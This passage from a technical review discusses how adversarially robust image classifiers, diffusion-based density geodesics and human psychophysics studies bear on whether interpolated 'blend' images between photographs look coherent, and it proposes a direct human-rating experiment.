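Each generator in these experiments produces only one kind of image, either animal faces, human faces or, in some of the counterfactual tests, plant leaves. A path between two faces can keep the eyes and nose in roughly the same places, so it is much easier to construct than a path between arbitrary photographs of a dog and a cat. Zaher and colleagues warn that their method can't fix a poor generator. Their networks are robust only to small changes to images like those in ImageNet, so the distance is most reliable when the generator produces images like these and neighbouring frames are close together.

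### A distance based on probability

A generator can also supply a distance without any classifier. Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space*, define the length of a path γ as

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\|\dot\gamma(t)\|}{p(\gamma(t))}\,dt$$

where p is the probability density of the image at each point and γ̇ is the speed along the path. A stretch through images half as probable counts as twice as long, so the shortest path tends to stay among probable images. A diffusion model estimates the direction in which an image becomes more probable, and this is enough to search for such a path. Yu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, whose latent space has 16,384 dimensions.

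The researchers tested whether real sequences are shortest paths under this distance. They made 40 computer-generated clips, each with 100 frames showing a cube, sphere or cylinder while one thing changed, such as the camera position, the lighting or the object's size. For each clip, they calculated how strongly the distance pushed the path away from its current shape. This push is zero on a shortest path. On average, it was small for the clips and close to its value on optimised paths, but larger when the researchers bent or smoothed the clips' paths. They conclude that many clips approximately follow shortest paths.

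Simple, natural changes can thus lie near shortest paths even when the distance does not come from a robust classifier. However, these clips are far simpler than the films that Toosi and Issa used. The test also shows only that small alterations make the paths worse, so a shorter path could still exist elsewhere.

The method worked less well for paths between photographs. On 100 pairs of animal or human faces, optimising the path halved the variation in LPIPS between neighbouring frames, from 0.032 to 0.016. But it made the path slightly longer in total LPIPS, from 0.874 to 0.960, and worsened the FID, the ordinary version of R-FID, from 24.71 to 33.87. Yu and colleagues caution that FID is unreliable for such small sets. They also found that the method handles large camera movements poorly, perhaps because the search gets stuck near its starting path.

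*Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) reports that density-based distances pull paths towards probable images, and that the paths lose texture as a result. It cites earlier work in which more probable samples had less perceptual detail. It proposes a different metric for diffusion models, which preserved fine details of the endpoint images along the path.

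## What human observers see in images matched to a representation

Researchers judged most of the blends described so far by eye or with automatic scores. Tests with other observers were small, such as the one in which four people compared images decoded from logits. Several larger studies measured what observers see in images that a search has fitted to a network. None used a point between two given photographs as the target, but most tested the same kind of search.

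### Matching reconstructions to photographs

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, asked online workers to compare photographs with their inversions. The search for each inversion started from random noise and used no natural-image prior. Three workers completed each survey of 100 images.

In one task, workers saw a reconstruction and chose whether it looked more like the original photograph or the noise that the search had started from. In another, they matched reconstructions to three photographs, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Three random photographs are often easy to tell apart, so a harder version used photographs that people had previously rated as similar. The results for networks trained on ImageNet were:

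| Network | Closer to the photograph than to the noise | Matched to the right photograph | Matched among similar photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 0% | 33.3% | not tested |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 5.3% | 38.4% | not tested |
| Standard VGG-16 | 0% | 34.0% | not tested |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 96.0% | 87.8% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Robust VGG-16 | 95.5% | 91.8% | 90.7% |

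Human observers therefore confirm the contrast that Engstrom and colleagues saw in their inversions. The robust ResNet-50 here is a different network from theirs and is more accurate on unaltered photographs. But the comparison with noise is an easy test, since even a blurry patch of the right colours looks more like a photograph than static does. Matching among similar photographs is harder, though it still doesn't measure whether the reconstruction looks like a plausible scene.

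Adversarial training did not always have this effect. On CIFAR-10, workers judged the reconstruction closer to the photograph 96.0% of the time for a robust ResNet-18 but only 38.8% of the time for a robust VGG-16. The two networks were about equally accurate under attack, at 50.9% and 48.4%.

Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS in place of workers to test more networks. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, scored zero on this measure. By contrast, Goodwin and colleagues' one-step training still gave smooth blends. But LPIPS may be too strict. It matched only 53.6% of reconstructions from the robust ResNet-50 in the table to the photograph rather than the noise, while people did so 99.5% of the time.

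### Naming images matched at each layer

A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen layer of a network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked people to name the object in a metamer without seeing the original photograph. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should still recognise the object.

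The researchers made metamers of 400 photographs, again starting from noise. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's better than those of random pairs of images match each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label.

Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. The 12 experiments with images had 270 participants, usually about 20 per experiment. No participant saw more than one version of the same photograph, so nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering the original.

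In ten standard networks, people's recognition of metamers fell from layer to layer. Those from early layers were generally recognisable and looked much like the original photographs. By the last layers, recognition was close to the 6% expected from guessing. Many of these images looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. Neither training without labels nor training on images that discourage reliance on texture prevented the decline.

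Adversarial training made metamers from deep layers much more recognisable in both ResNet-50 and AlexNet, but training on random changes of the same size did not. This doesn't conflict with Toosi and Issa's result, because the noise that helped their networks recover video frames was far stronger. People still recognised deep-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks less often than photographs. Feather and colleagues add that choosing from 16 categories makes recognition look better than it is, because people can sometimes guess correctly from a badly distorted image.

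The nearly perfect scores in Nanda and colleagues' surveys probably reflect an easier task. Their workers could compare a reconstruction with the photograph for as long as they liked, whereas Feather and colleagues' participants had to name the matched image after a glimpse. Feather and colleagues also matched activations at the classifier's output, which keeps less information than the penultimate layer. People can match an image to its target and still find it hard to recognise on its own. Naming is the more relevant test for blends, because there is no original image halfway between a dog and a cat to compare them with.

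Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. The correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant, so a more robust network will not necessarily produce better blends.

Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but the one that reduced aliasing by blurring before each loss of resolution gave much more recognisable metamers than the one with a first stage modelled on V1. Reducing aliasing helped mainly at intermediate layers and made little difference at the last ones. This fits Hénaff and Simoncelli's success with smoother pooling at a middle layer of VGG-16, and suggests the same change might improve blends less when they are made from the penultimate layer.

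Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a standard network ignores is specific to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of these quirks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* applies this idea by matching one image to several networks, switching between them every few steps. The resulting images can be recognisable even for late layers. The same method could be used to make blends, but they would show what the networks have in common rather than how any one network organises images.

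### How a prior changes the verdict

Nanda and colleagues ran the inversions in three ways. One used no prior. Another favoured meaningful images by requiring the match to survive small changes in colour, size and rotation. The third deliberately looked for an image that fitted the representation but had a large LPIPS distance from the photograph. The table gives the share of reconstructions that LPIPS placed closer to the photograph than to the noise:

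| Search | Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | Standard ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Robust ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 0% | 51.0% | 0% | 63.3% |
| Favouring meaningful images | 16.3% | 45.8% | 21.1% | 79.0% |
| Avoiding resemblance | 0% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The prior made standard networks look better. The search that avoided resemblance made nearly every network look bad. Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without any prior.

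People did not judge the images in this table. The last row is also partly circular, because LPIPS both guided the search and scored the result. But in the printed examples, the images from this search look nothing like their targets, even for robust networks. A robust network can therefore give a photograph and an unrecognisable image nearly the same representation. When an ordinary search produces a coherent blend, it shows which images the search tends to reach, but other images with the same representation may not be coherent.

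Feather and colleagues tested a prior's effect on human recognition by adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty and a limit on extreme pixel values when making metamers for a standard AlexNet. Twenty participants recognised these metamers more often than those made without the prior, but less often than metamers made without it for an adversarially trained network. Smoothing the images is evidently not enough to reproduce the benefit of adversarial training. The prior also tended to make the activations match less well, so some of the improvement came with a looser fit to the target.

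Both studies started their searches from noise. Nanda and colleagues report that the seed had little effect, but their published comparison covers only two strengths of noise, in the search that avoided resemblance. It doesn't include searches that started from a photograph or a pixel blend, the cases where the interpretation of interpolated sequences is most uncertain.

### Small changes that move people between categories

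Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, studied the region between categories more directly. They searched for a limited change to a photograph that would make a ResNet-50 assign it another label, for example "cat" instead of "dog". They then showed the changed images to a total of 119 people, for 0.2 seconds per image, and asked which of the nine Restricted ImageNet categories each image belonged to.

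The main tests allowed images to change by an ℓ2 distance of up to 30, or about 20 brightness levels out of 255 when spread evenly across the image. Random changes of this size don't disturb recognition, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

When people saw images changed using a robust network trained at ε = 3, they chose the intended new category 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. When the changes were meant only to make the original label wrong, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched it. Changes found with a standard network barely affected people's answers. People typically needed a change about twice as large as robust networks did for the same disruption.

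Gaziv and colleagues also tested pixel blends, moving each photograph in a straight line towards a random photograph of the intended category and stopping at the same distance limit. People hardly ever reported the new category. A distance of 30 is less than a quarter of the way to a typical second photograph, so the original still dominates the blend. But changes of the same size made using a robust network can produce an image that people often take for another animal. This helps explain how a search could turn a pixel blend into a single animal without rebuilding the whole picture.

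Networks adversarially trained at ε = 3 and ε = 10 both changed people's answers reliably, and ε = 3 needed slightly smaller changes. A network trained at ε = 1 was much less effective. An experiment on blends that tested only one robust network could therefore miss the best setting or mistake one setting's poor results for a general failure.

Gaziv and colleagues also tried to make images that combined two categories, such as frog and bird, or primate and fish. If they had fully succeeded, people would have chosen each category about half the time. The results fell short of this, but images made with the robust network often combined recognisable features of both animals rather than placing the animals side by side.

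However, evenly divided answers are weak evidence of a coherent hybrid. A double exposure of a frog and a bird could also split the answers evenly, because some people would notice the frog and others the bird. People can also choose the intended label for a poor image. When the search started from noise, people chose the intended category 70% of the time, more often than with photographs, although the images for some categories were often unconvincing.

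Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated ambiguous handwritten digits. In some searches they looked for an image to which a network gave two labels equal probability, and in others for one that two networks labelled differently. They used a diffusion model to keep the digits realistic. After exclusions, the data contained 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images.

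For most images, at least 80% of the answers were one or both of the intended digits. Wei and colleagues counted an image as balanced if each intended digit also received at least 10% of the answers. Each image received only about six answers on average, so a single answer naming the other digit could meet that threshold. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) extends the approach to facial expressions, with 22,450 answers about 1,678 images.

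Training a network further on each person's answers improved its predictions for 241 of the 246 people. If people place the boundary between two digits differently, they probably also differ on where a sequence turns from cat to dog. Averaging their answers could then make a sudden change look gradual. For example, if half the observers see the switch at the third frame and half at the fifth, the average shows an intermediate stage that nobody saw.

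### Targets that no photograph has

Inversions and metamers are made to match the representation of an existing image, so at least one image matches the target exactly. An interpolated target may have no exact match, so a network could pass both tests and still produce poor blends.

Nanda and colleagues came closer to this situation when they also inverted images of random noise, which are unlike anything in the training data. Workers judged the robust ResNet-50's reconstructions closer to the target than to the starting noise 70.7% of the time for one kind of noise and 93.6% for another, compared with 99.5% for photographs. For the robust VGG-16, the figures were 29.8% and 46.9%. Much of the drop may be because patches of noise are hard to compare. Each target representation still came from an actual image, so an exact match existed.

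In one test, Gaziv and colleagues averaged a robust network's representations of 60 photographs of an animal, then altered other images to bring their representations closer to that average. The average might not match any image. People often reported the intended animal, though less often on average than in the main tests. This is encouraging for blends because it shows that an averaged representation can guide a search towards something people recognise. But all 60 photographs showed the same kind of animal, and the limit of 30 may have stopped the search far from its target. Averaging the representations of a dog and a cat could still produce a point that corresponds to neither animal nor a believable hybrid.

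No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to rate interpolated sequences from robust and standard networks. The closest earlier study, *Texture Mixer* (2019), asked people which of two texture interpolations they found more attractive, using 90 examples for each pair of methods and five answers per example. It shows that such comparisons are practical, but a preference doesn't reveal whether the rejected image had ghosting, dull colours or some other fault.

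### A direct test of blends

A direct test would give every network the same pairs of photographs, chosen at random before anyone had seen the results. Some pairs would show the same kind of animal and others different kinds. A third group would pair the first and last frames of short films whose correct middle frames are known.

The experiment would compare a standard network with robust ones trained at ε = 1, 3 and 10, all sharing an architecture and training schedule, with more than one training run of each if possible. Each search would run from four seeds: noise, each of the two photographs, and their pixel blend. The main comparison would use no natural-image prior. A second could add the same prior for every network to measure how much the prior hides differences between them.

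The experimenters would also record how far each final image's representation remained from its target, as a fraction of the distance between the two endpoints' representations. Without this figure, they could blame the network for a bad image that came from an unfinished search. They would need to measure the same distance for the plain pixel blend. If the blend already fits almost as well as the final image, the search could improve the fit only slightly by changing it.

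Observers would answer three kinds of question:

- **Recognisability.** After a brief view, they name what they saw, with "a mixture" and "nothing recognisable" among the choices. They don't see the endpoints first, since these would give away the answer.
- **Ghosting.** They say whether the image shows one scene or two pictures on top of each other. Unaltered photographs and pixel blends, mixed in at random, show how well each person can tell the difference.
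- **Evenness of change.** They see two pairs of frames from a sequence and say which pair differs more.

*Psychophysical-Score* (2022) describes a suitable method for the last question, maximum-likelihood difference scaling, and applies it to seven-image sequences with an object at each end and five composites between them. The method gives each frame i a position ψᵢ on a perceptual scale from 0 to 1. It assumes that an observer comparing the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) chooses the second when

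$$|\psi_d-\psi_c| - |\psi_b-\psi_a| + e > 0$$

where e is a random error. The positions that make the observed answers most likely show how the sequence looked to that person. In a perfectly even sequence of seven frames, they would be 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.83 and 1. Positions of 0, 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.92, 0.96 and 1 would reveal a sudden switch after the fourth frame. Seven frames give only 35 comparisons between pairs that don't overlap, so one person can judge a whole sequence. Pixel blends might also score well on evenness, which is why the test needs the question about ghosting too.

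Reconstructing single photographs from noise would give a realistic upper limit on how recognisable the blends can be. If people can't recognise a network's reconstruction of one dog, they are unlikely to recognise its blend of a dog and a cat. If the reconstructions are clear but the blends are not, the problem lies in the region between the photographs' representations. If the blends are coherent only when the search starts from a pixel blend, much of their coherence depends on that starting image.

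Such a test is feasible. With 60 pairs of photographs, five intermediate frames, four networks and four seeds, it would need 4,800 images. If ten people named each image, the test would collect 48,000 answers, fewer than half as many as Wei and colleagues collected for handwritten digits.
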